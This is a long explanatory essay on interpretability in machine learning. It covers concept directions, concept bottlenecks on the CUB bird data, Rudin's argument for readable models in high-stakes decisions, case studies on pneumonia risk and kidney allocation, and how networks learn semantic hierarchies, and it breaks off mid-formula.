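# Connecting machine learning models to human concepts so that people can understand them

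## What does it mean to understand a model in human terms?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs and how to build models whose workings people can follow. Models are hard to understand partly because they store what they have learned as millions or billions of numbers, while people reason with concepts, such as "bird" or "overdue loan", which they name with words and arrange into categories and theories. Understanding a model in human terms means connecting its numbers to human concepts well enough that a person can use those concepts to predict what the model will do.

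One reason to understand a model in human terms is to find its errors. In 2015 Google's Photos service labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019) report in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* that Google responded by removing "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" from the product's vocabulary, and that this workaround was still in place almost three years later. They suspect that nobody could quickly find and fix the faulty part of the model, though they acknowledge that Google may have had other reasons.

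Understanding a model is also useful when the model works well. A doctor who receives a heart-disease prediction based on a scan of the patient's eye needs to know which information in the scan led to the prediction before acting on it. Rudner and Toner (2021) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that courts, employers and banks also assume that someone can explain a decision. A model may also contain knowledge that people lack. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe a project in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program of superhuman strength, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

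### A network that names birds

One example is CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), it contains 11,788 images of 200 species, annotated for 312 visual attributes. The attributes are the sort of thing a birdwatcher would mention. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) selects six that separate Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow, including "yellow eyebrow" and "striped chest."

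Suppose someone trains a neural network on the photographs and species names but not the attributes. The network receives each photograph as pixel values, which for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels means 150,528 numbers. It passes these through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before into a new list, and the last layer gives a score for every species. Researchers call each number in an intermediate list an activation, and the whole list the network's representation of that photograph at that layer.

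Rudner and Toner object to the phrase "black box" because anyone with access to the model can look at these lists of numbers, and researchers understand the arithmetic. But the link from the numbers to anything a person cares about is missing. Rudner and Toner contrast the network with a linear model that predicts a salary from age and years of schooling. That model has one main parameter for each variable, so a person can read off how much an extra year of schooling adds to the prediction. Comparing the two parameters takes some care, since their size depends on the units.

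A single number in a neural network usually doesn't represent one human concept. Silva and colleagues give the example of a model that represents each word as a list of numbers. The position where "pear" has its highest value also has high values for "action", "records", "government" and "search". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes individual units, or neurons, in image and language networks that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts.

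This is why researchers often look at directions instead of single numbers. A direction is a vector in the space of activations, and it can combine many numbers. For example, in a toy layer with only three numbers, a photograph of a bird with a striped chest might give (0.2, 1.3, 0.7) and one of a bird with a plain chest (0.9, 0.1, 1.4). Multiplying each list, entry by entry, with the vector (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and adding the results gives 0.92 for the striped bird and −0.46 for the plain one. If thousands of other photographs divide in the same way, the vector is a candidate for the concept "striped chest".

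A researcher can also move a representation along the direction. Adding the vector once to the plain bird's list gives (0.3, 0.9, 1.4), which scores 0.54. The researcher then feeds the altered list into the remaining layers to see whether the predicted species changes. Changing an input or an internal variable to see the effect on the output is called an intervention.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the general problem mathematically. They treat a model's state as a point in a vector space E_m, whose axes correspond to data such as input features and activations. People work in a different space, E_h, whose axes correspond to human concepts. An interpretation is a function g from E_m to E_h. Kim and colleagues build theirs by representing concepts as directions in E_m. For example, they use a direction for stripes to measure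 how strongly stripes influence a network's prediction of "zebra". They accept that g may fail on parts of the model and will never cover every human concept.

The idea that concepts correspond to straight directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list considerable evidence for it and many counterexamples, and they call it a useful approximation in some settings.

### The two halves of a concept

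The word "concept" has so far meant something in a person's head and also something in a network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the developer Guide Labs, keep the two apart by defining a concept as a pair:

c = (z_c, m_c)

The model computes with the first half, z_c, which may be an activation, a single dimension or an embedding (a learned vector that stands for some item). It must help produce the output, and modifying it must be able to change the model's behaviour. The second half, m_c, is the description people read. In the Guide Labs system, it consists of a short label, a one-sentence description and a set of characteristic words. For the bird network, z_c might be the direction from the toy example, and m_c might be the label "striped chest" with the sentence "dark streaks run down the breast".

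The requirement that z_c help produce the output is easy to overlook, but it excludes much of what can be decoded from a network. For example, the bird network's activations may carry information about whether there is water in the background, and a researcher could train a small classifier, known as a probe, to detect it. But if the species scores do not depend on that information, the network is not using "water" to identify the species. *Concept Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that a match between the geometry of a network's representations and the relations between human concepts is evidence, but not a guarantee, that the model uses those concepts as people do.

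A description and the model variable it describes can each exist without the other. Guide Labs wrote its descriptions first, distilling millions of documents into a library of over 33,000 concepts before the model that would use them existed. A variable that a model relies on but nobody can describe is a bigger problem for interpretability. Madsen and colleagues would not call such a variable a concept, because they require that a domain expert be able to recognise one. Barez and colleagues would, because they define a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. The looser definition seems preferable because it leaves open whether people have words for a given variable, which has to be found out case by case.

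Human concepts are less fixed than their labels suggest. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) describes a machine and a person as two observers of the same input, each mapping it to their own set of variables. Names belong to the person's set, which varies with expertise and with the task. Labels can also be wrong for individual images. In the version of the CUB bird dataset that most researchers use, every image of a species has the same attribute labels, which come from a majority vote. A sparrow photographed from behind is therefore labeled as having a striped chest if its species does. A network variable that perfectly tracked visible chest stripes would disagree with that label, because the photograph doesn't show the chest.

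### How people organise concepts

People usually understand concepts in relation to one another. They know that a canary is a bird and that a bird is an animal, and they use this to reason about canaries they have never seen. A taxonomy represents this knowledge as a hierarchy in which each step leads from a narrower category to a broader one.

An ontology adds other kinds of relation and defines what each one means. It might record that every bird has a beak, that canaries are a kind of bird, and that nothing is both a bird and a fish. A program can then derive that canaries have beaks and are not fish, although nobody entered either fact.

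A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, often particular things. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Eiffel Tower, linked to the Arc de Triomphe by the relation "is near". Knowledge graphs and concept hierarchies overlap. The paper treats a hierarchy as a knowledge graph in which every link leads from the specific to the general, such as from "cardiologist" to a broader category of doctor.

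Several of these structures are large and long established. WordNet organises English words by meaning, and the World Health Organization's classification of diseases places frontal sinusitis under respiratory infections. Researchers can compare a model with these explicit structures to examine how its concepts relate, which a list of the concepts doesn't show. Two bird networks might both have variables for sparrows and warblers. If one mostly confuses one kind of sparrow with another, and the other confuses sparrows with brown leaves, the first has arranged its categories more as a birdwatcher would.

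The human structures are also imperfect. No individual's knowledge matches WordNet exactly, and when Boggust and colleagues had four medical experts audit a clinical dataset in this way, the audit exposed known flaws in the disease hierarchy. The World Health Organization had recently addressed some of them.

### Two sides of the work

Much research starts from the model and tries to relate what it has learned to what people already know. For example, researchers might ask whether a network trained on bird images has a variable for striped chests, or whether its groupings follow the families that ornithologists use. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes much of this effort as connecting a network's representations to simpler spaces that researchers can understand. *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning*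 (2019) reviews older work that links vectors to the symbols of logic and knowledge bases, for example by treating a concept as a region of a vector space.

Such questions assume that people already have the right words. The other line of work drops that assumption and tries to expand what people know about models by developing theories of what kinds of things a network's parts are, what operations the network performs on them, and what would count as explaining it. For example, even a complete list of the bird network's concepts would not explain how the network uses a bird's eyebrow and chest to identify its species.

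*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) draws on cognitive science because psychologists have long had to explain the human brain, an intelligent system they could not read directly. It distinguishes semantic interpretation, which means identifying the representations a model has learned and uses, from algorithmic interpretation, which means identifying the operations the model performs on them. Semantic interpretation is closer to the search for human concepts in a model. Algorithmic interpretation requires descriptions of procedures, and ordinary vocabulary has few terms for the procedures inside a neural network.

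Rudner and Toner wrote in 2021 that the field lacked a common, well-defined vocabulary and that words such as "transparency" and "reliability" were used loosely. Five years later, Barez and colleagues report the same problem with "concept", "feature" and even "mechanistic interpretability", the name of the research programme they survey. Without agreed terms, researchers can appear to disagree about a model when they only disagree about what a word means. Readers can also mistake a weak result (this change alters the model's behaviour) for a much stronger one (this is how the model produces the behaviour).

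Hewitt and colleagues see understanding and controlling machines as a single problem of communication. People need to learn concepts that machines have and convey their own concepts to machines. This view rests on the premise that human and machine concepts only partly overlap.

### Before training or after it

In either kind of work, researchers have to decide when to address interpretability. If a museum already runs a good bird classifier, a researcher can gather photographs of striped chests, search the network's activations for a matching direction, and intervene on that direction to test whether it affects the species scores. This is post-hoc interpretation, which explains a model after it has been trained without interpretability in mind.

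The museum could instead train a new network that is interpretable by design, meaning that people can read a specified part of its computation. One way is to include a concept bottleneck, a layer that scores named attributes such as "yellow eyebrow" and "striped chest". The network then predicts the species from those scores alone. On CUB, the layer usually scores 112 attributes, reduced from the original 312.

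Kim and colleagues chose the post-hoc approach because it suits people who already have a model that performs well and do not want to change or retrain it. It also lets users ask about concepts that nobody thought of beforehand. The drawback, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, is that one has to make sure the explanation correctly reflects a complicated model.

Madsen and colleagues consider this drawback too serious to accept. They argue that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it gives a network no reason to form variables that match human descriptions. Post-hoc methods therefore search for a structure that the network was never trained to have. Guide Labs builds an alternative, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is careful. The researchers accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in a given case and deny only that standard practice ensures it. They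 also don't promise full transparency for their own models. Their guarantee covers particular questions, such as how much each concept contributed to an output, and most individual neurons remain as obscure as before.

A bottleneck is limited because someone must list its concepts in advance. Barez and colleagues think this makes it a poor fit for safety work, where people often worry about failures that no one foresaw. They reserve the label "interpretable by design" for models with structural constraints that still let the model form its own concepts, for example a limit on how many connections or activations may be in use. In its wider sense, the label also covers bottlenecks, since people shape both kinds of model before they are finished.

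A more radical choice is to use only models simple enough to read from end to end, like the one that predicts salaries. Rudner and Toner suggested in 2021 that this might be the best option for now, wherever it is possible. However, choosing a simple type of model doesn't guarantee that people can follow it. Silva and colleagues cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's observation that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

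## Why not use only models simple enough to read?

The advice to use only simple models can mean several things. It may mean that courts, hospitals and banks should use readable models wherever a mistake could seriously harm someone. It may mean that readable models should be the default for data in tables, whose columns, such as age or blood pressure, already mean something to people. Or it may mean that researchers should stop trying to explain complex models and study only those they can read.

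People often treat these proposals as the same, but they need different evidence. A lung scan can determine a patient's treatment, but it is an image rather than a table of data. The fact that a simple model predicts loan defaults well gives us no reason to expect that a simple model could translate Chinese.

The best-known case for readable models is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Its proposal concerns high-stakes decisions, and its evidence comes largely from data in tables. Rudin accepts that opaque models are useful for finding out how accurate a prediction can be, and she wants more work on neural networks with readable parts, so she isn't asking researchers to use only simple models. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow, and interpretable if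 people have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what they know about the subject.

### Rudin's argument

Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For many high-stakes problems, an interpretable model can be as accurate as a black box.
2. An explanation of a black box is a separate model, which will sometimes be wrong about the black box.
3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful.
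4. Black boxes are hard to combine with outside information and easy to operate wrongly.
5. Therefore, people who make high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model unless nobody can build one that is accurate enough.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about accuracy, because if black boxes predicted much better, people might reasonably put up with poor explanations. Rudin draws on her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models helped more than switching algorithms, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. After the team corrected these, its most accurate predictors were small models with meaningful features.

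Her other main example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again after leaving jail. Many American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that takes more than 130 factors into account. Rudin compares it with a model from a learning algorithm called CORELS, which fits in four lines:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
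- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two have similar rates of true and false positives. CORELS finds its list by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to check them all, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to discard most of them, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

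The comparison with COMPAS gives Rudin's claim only limited support. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that, judging from its documentation, people could probably interpret it if the company published it. The example therefore shows that three rules can match a secret questionnaire, but not that they can match a large neural network. Rudin has more direct support from studies she cites in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

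She objects, partly on logical grounds, to explaining a black box with a simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the black box. If it is imperfect, it misdescribes the black box in some cases, and users can't tell which.

Matching the outputs isn't enough either. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both correlated with race. An imitation that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, and people would wrongly conclude that the original model uses race too. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake about COMPAS.

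This objection is weaker against research that looks inside a network. A researcher who changes one internal variable and observes the effect may show that a bird network relies on a direction for striped chests. That finding explains little about the rest of the network, but it can be true without reproducing the whole model.

Rudin uses saliency maps as an example of explanations that leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered to a network. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show a user which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

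Courts that use COMPAS also face practical problems. It does not consider how serious the current offence is, so judges have to adjust for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they have to. Long questionnaires also lead to mistakes. If each form has 130 entries and clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin suggests two possible rules for regulators. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would at least make people try them. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, most people who use machine learning never try an interpretable model.

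### A model that people can read in full

Lists of rules are awkward for gradual effects, such as a risk that rises with age. A common readable alternative is the generalized additive model. For the risk that a patient dies, it has the form

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death. The x's are facts about the patient, b is a baseline, and each f is a curve learned from data that gives the amount to add or subtract for each value of one fact. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains why this is a useful compromise. The curves can bend, so the model can fit patterns that a linear model misses, but each curve depends on only one fact. A person can therefore read the whole model from one graph per fact.

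In an invented example, b is −2.2. A patient's age adds 0.6, fast breathing adds 0.5 and a history of asthma subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% risk of death.

The negative number for asthma should worry a doctor, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. It comes from a real case that Caruana and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was among the most accurate. But a system that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

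The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. A hospital that sent these patients home because of the prediction would have denied them the care that made them low-risk. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody had noticed.

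Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on pneumonia data, and it also learned that asthma lowers risk. This time the error was in a single visible term, which doctors could correct. In the invented example, setting the term to zero raises the patient's estimated risk from 20% to 25%.

So a readable model can make the same mistake as any other model trained on the same records. Its advantage is that someone with medical knowledge can see the mistake, though someone without that knowledge might conclude from the same graph that asthma protects people.

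### Why a simple model may be accurate

It may seem surprising that a handful of rules or curves could compete with a model that has thousands of parameters. Rudin's explanation involves the Rashomon set, named after a film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

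Here F is the set of models considered, L(f) is the loss of model f (a measure of its errors), f* is the model with the lowest loss, and ε is the margin that counts as "almost as well".

Real datasets are finite and noisy, so many different models may fall within the margin. Rudin suspects this is common, because quite different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data. If the set of such models is large and varied, it probably includes some that simpler models can approximate well, and those simpler models may belong to the set too.

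A toy calculation shows why the size of the Rashomon set matters. Suppose each of 5,000 simple models has the same independent chance of falling in the set. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, the probability that at least one of them is in the set is about 5%. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability is over 99%.

The argument can fail because real simple models aren't scattered at random like this. Thousands of large networks might classify photographs almost equally well while every short list of rules about individual pixels does little better than guessing. The Rashomon set would be large but contain no such list. Rudin herself says that sparsity makes no sense for pixels. Her argument gives people a reason to look for a simple model, especially when the features are already meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

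When the Rashomon set is large, a small change to the data may lead an algorithm to choose a completely different model that is just as accurate. Rudin sees this as an opportunity, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But a readable and accurate model may then be only one of several possible accounts of the data.

### What readability costs in accuracy

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, covers only readable models. It compares nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 datasets and seven methods for sorting cases into two classes on another 79. The methods that usually predicted numbers best were the explainable boosting machine (a modern additive model) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For classification, no method was consistently best, and a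 dataset's characteristics didn't reliably indicate which method would perform best on it.

The benchmark compares readable methods with one another, so it can't show how much accuracy people lose by giving up black boxes. It does suggest that a disappointing result from one readable method proves little, because another might do much better on the same data. However, methods that search explicitly for small models took significantly longer to train.

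*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compares simpler models with four kinds of black box, including neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees), on tables of data. For the eight classification datasets, it reports the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The black boxes averaged 0.917, an additive model with smooth curves 0.900, and a linear model 0.883. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the additive model ranked 17 fewer correctly than the average black box.

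That loss is small, but it may understate what a careful user would give up, because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of model. Someone who picked the best one for each dataset would probably do better.

Additive models miss interactions between features. If two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together, a sum of one curve per drug cannot represent the danger. Some additive models add terms for selected pairs of features, which people can still plot, but interactions among many features soon become unreadable.

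The same study strengthens Rudin's case. To measure how much of a black box common explanations convey, Selbæk and Hammer turned each explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it assigns to the features. The best of these predictors, from a popular method called SHAP, scored 0.895, slightly below the additive model trained directly on the data. They also prove that when features are independent, the best additive summary of a black box omits exactly its interactions. So a bank that explains its black box with one curve per feature shows its customers no more about interactions than an additive model would, even though the black box uses those interactions in its decisions.

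### Leaving the hard cases to a black box

If simple models do nearly as well as complex ones on average, they may do just as well on most cases and badly on a few. A hybrid system could use a readable model for the easy cases and a complex model for the rest.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for donated kidneys. In the United States, officials offer a kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority. This can take so long that the kidney becomes unusable, and nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. Officials can instead place a kidney out of sequence, which is faster but skips patients with higher priority. The system therefore estimates the probability p that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers.

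Pollack and colleagues set the penalty for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence at 1 and the penalty for needlessly sending a kidney out of sequence at 0.5. If p is the probability that a kidney is not hard to place, the expected penalty is 1 − p for staying in sequence and 0.5p for leaving it. Staying is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ 0.5p, or p ≥ 2/3.

Two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules extracted from a random forest, apply this threshold. Each gives a range for p and recommends an action only if the whole range lies on one side of 2/3. If only one model makes a recommendation, the system follows it. If both abstain or they disagree, the system defers. In practice a person could then decide, but in the study the decision went to XGBoost, a black box made of many decision trees.

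The readable models settled 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys. The average cost was 9.1% higher than if XGBoost had decided every case, and accuracy was 0.802 instead of 0.815. The extra cost was very uneven:

| Readable models that made a recommendation | Share of kidneys | Cost with the hybrid | Cost with XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in agreement | 79.4% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Decision tree only | 7.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
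| Rule set only | 6.4% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Neither, or they disagreed | 6.5% | left to XGBoost | 0.202 |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.143 | 0.131 |

About two-thirds of the extra cost came from kidneys on which only one readable model made a recommendation. A more cautious system could defer those kidneys too. This would avoid most of the extra cost, but readable rules would then cover only about 79% of kidneys.

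The loss matters for patients. Among better-quality kidneys that hospitals had discarded, the hybrid flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079, a difference of 159. Not every flagged kidney would have reached a patient.

However, these scores measure agreement with past decisions, some of which may have been wrong. Because the rules were readable, Pollack and colleagues could use an automated, still exploratory review to compare all 113 with the medical literature. The review recommended reversing eight. Six of those sent kidneys from donors with acute kidney injury out of sequence, although recent studies suggest that many such kidneys work well. As with asthma, the models had learned a real pattern in what hospitals did, and people reading the rules could question whether the practice should continue.

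*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) studies how to choose which cases a decision tree should defer to a black box. The method counts errors and adds a penalty λ for every deferred case. Suppose 100 training cases end up at the same leaf, or endpoint, of the tree. The tree gets 20 of them wrong, and the black box gets 8 wrong. With λ = 0.05, the total for deferring is 8 + 100 × 0.05 = 13, which is less than 20, so the tree defers. With λ = 0.15, the total is 23, so the tree answers these cases itself. Raising λ makes more of the decisions readable and usually increases errors.

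They also tried this on the CUB bird photographs. A decision tree that checks at most eight named attributes matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model whose final stage was a network with 60,000 parameters. The tree classified 57% of the images on its own. Even for those, a neural network had to detect the attributes in the photograph, so only the last step was readable.

Hybrids have a weakness if the aim is to justify decisions to the people affected. Someone whose case goes to the black box can learn which rule sent it there, but not the reason for the black box's decision. In the kidney study, the deferred cases were concentrated among kidneys of middling quality, where officials might most want a reason.

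### Do people understand simple models?

So far, "readable" has meant that a model has a simple form, which is separate from whether people understand it. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) gives useful terms for discussing that understanding. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and work out the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation.

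Lipton objects that a simple model can fail to be either simulatable or decomposable. A linear model with thousands of features is not simulatable, because nobody could do the sum in their head. If its features are products of elaborate processing, it isn't decomposable either. A loan officer can make sense of a weight of 0.4 on "age", but not of the same weight on the third component of a statistical transformation of 50 variables. Lipton points out that linear models often need such features to compete with neural networks, which can work with rawer and more familiar inputs. Making a simple model accurate may therefore reduce the readability that was the reason for using it.

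This objection weakens the claim that simple models are both accurate and readable, but how much depends on the data. Rudin's strongest examples use age and prior offences, which need no elaborate processing. The kidney rules are somewhere in between, because doctors can follow each rule but nobody could keep all 113 in mind.

Even a small decision tree can mislead its readers. *No silver bullet* argues that interpretable models must themselves be explained. For example, a tree might first check whether a patient has a fever and predict an infection if so. If not, it checks whether the white blood cell count is high and predicts an infection if it is. For a patient with no fever but a high count, the path through the tree reads "no fever, high count, therefore infection". The high count is enough for this prediction, and the tree would have made the same one if the patient had a fever, but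 a reader could easily think that the lack of fever contributed.

Researchers can also test understanding directly, although they have no standard way to do it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) gave people formulas and multiple-choice questions about them. Some questions measured simulatability by asking for a formula's output, and others measured decomposability by asking how the formula behaves when one variable changes.

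The best-known experiments are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018). Participants saw descriptions of apartments and a model's predictions of their prices, first for ten apartments in training and then for twelve in a test. The models were all linear, but some used two features and others eight. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. In the test, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

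People who could see the workings of a model with two features were best at guessing its predictions, as advocates of simple models would expect. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than other participants did. For unusual apartments, where the model made large mistakes, those who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting the mistakes. The researchers suspected that participants had too much information to process.

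These results are evidence against the idea that showing people a simple model will make them better at supervising it, but they are weaker evidence against Rudin's proposal. The participants were members of the public making quick estimates, while the pneumonia and kidney examples involve specialists who can spend time examining a model before anyone uses it. Readability may help an expert audit a model even if it doesn't help a busy user notice a particular bad prediction.

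One response to Lipton's objection is to measure how well people understand the features and use those measurements when building the model. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood the features in two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about smokers. From the ten most predictive features, they kept the five that people rated as best understood, rather than the five most predictive. They report that accuracy stayed high. However, the ratings record only what people believe they understand, and the researchers have not yet tested whether users find the resulting explanations more helpful.

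### What a restriction on research would leave unexplained

The evidence so far that readable models can match complex ones comes mostly from data in tables. Systems that write text, recognise images or generate code use large neural networks, and nobody has a model small enough to read that does these jobs comparably well. If researchers studied only readable models, people would keep using these systems without anyone investigating how they work.

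Such investigations can find serious faults. Rudin mentions a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images. The word describes the X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs. Rudin uses the case to argue for interpretable models but concedes that an explanation of the network would also have revealed the problem.

An opaque model may also be the responsible choice in some cases. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if they can't see how it works. This argument is weak when a readable model is equally accurate, but it is stronger in a case like the kidney study, where the black box flagged more of the kidneys that hospitals had wrongly thrown away, if those kidneys were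 in fact usable.

Astronomers who photograph black holes collect data faster than they can analyse it. An image from 2018 observations appeared only in 2024, and machine learning could speed up the work. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers can trust an opaque method without understanding its workings, as long as other methods independently check its results. They see little need to make the method interpretable where such checks exist.

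That condition is hard to meet for many of the decisions Rudin has in mind. If a judge keeps someone in jail because a model predicts an arrest, nobody finds out whether the person would have been arrested if released. Good performance on past cases can also mislead, as it did with the pneumonia patients, because acting on a prediction may change the circumstances that made it accurate.

Those who favour restriction also reply that a readable model need not be small. Rudin describes a neural network for images that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The network uses these comparisons to reach its answer, so nobody has to construct an explanation afterwards. According to Rudin, such networks have been about as accurate as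 the ones they were adapted from. She thinks more of these models would exist if researchers learned how to build them, since most now train in deep learning and never try.

This is a good argument for putting more effort into interpretable design, but not for using only models that people can read in full. A person can see that the network rated two patches of feathers as similar, but nobody can read the layers that calculate the similarity. Concept bottlenecks have the same limitation.

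Even people who choose readable models may come to depend on opaque ones. An agent running on GPT-6, a large language model from OpenAI, reviewed the 113 kidney rules. It selected the medical papers and developed the criteria for judging the rules. Doctors can read the eight rules it proposed to reverse, but not GPT-6 itself.

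## How does a network get meaning from data?

Developers start a language model with random numbers and train it to predict the next word in a large body of text, without giving it a taxonomy. After training, the model's vector for "canary" lies near those of other birds, and the vectors for birds lie near those of other animals. This can happen because the things people group together also follow similar patterns in the data.

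### Meaning from context

In the 1950s, linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Someone who has never seen the word "siskin" can learn a lot from sentences in which a siskin perches, sings and lays eggs, because "finch" and "canary" appear in sentences like these. A network that has to predict the surrounding words can represent all three words with nearly the same numbers, so training tends to give them similar vectors.

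The clearest case is word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns one vector for each word. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, describe what it learns in terms of the quantity

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

Here P(i) is the probability of word i, and P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together. If two words each have a probability of 0.01, they would occur together by chance with probability 0.0001. If the actual probability is 0.0003, M is 1. If two words occur together only as often as chance predicts, M is 0.

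The word vectors come from the eigenvectors of the table of M values. An eigenvector is a pattern of weights, one per word, that multiplying by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of the table, and word2vec keeps those.

### Why broad categories come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how patterns like these emerge during training. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties:

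ŷ = W₂W₁x

The vector x identifies the item, the matrix W₁ turns x into an internal representation, and W₂ turns that representation into predicted properties ŷ. One matrix could compute anything these two can, but the extra layer changes how the network learns.

A slightly expanded version of their example has four items and seven properties:

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
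|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Counting the properties that each pair of items shares gives the item-overlap matrix:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
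| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. It treats all four items alike, so it corresponds to "living thing". The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) separates animals from plants and has eigenvalue 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The patterns (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) separate canary from salmon and oak from rose, and each has eigenvalue 1. The categories "animal" and "plant" result from which properties occur together, without anyone having entered them.

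Saxe and colleagues call each pattern, together with the properties that go with it, a mode. The strength of a mode in the data is its singular value s, which is the square root of the eigenvalue (2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1 here, leaving aside a constant that depends on how the items are encoded). They assume that training starts from small random weights, proceeds in small steps and uses uncorrelated inputs. The strength a of a mode inside the network then grows at the rate

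2a(s − a)/τ

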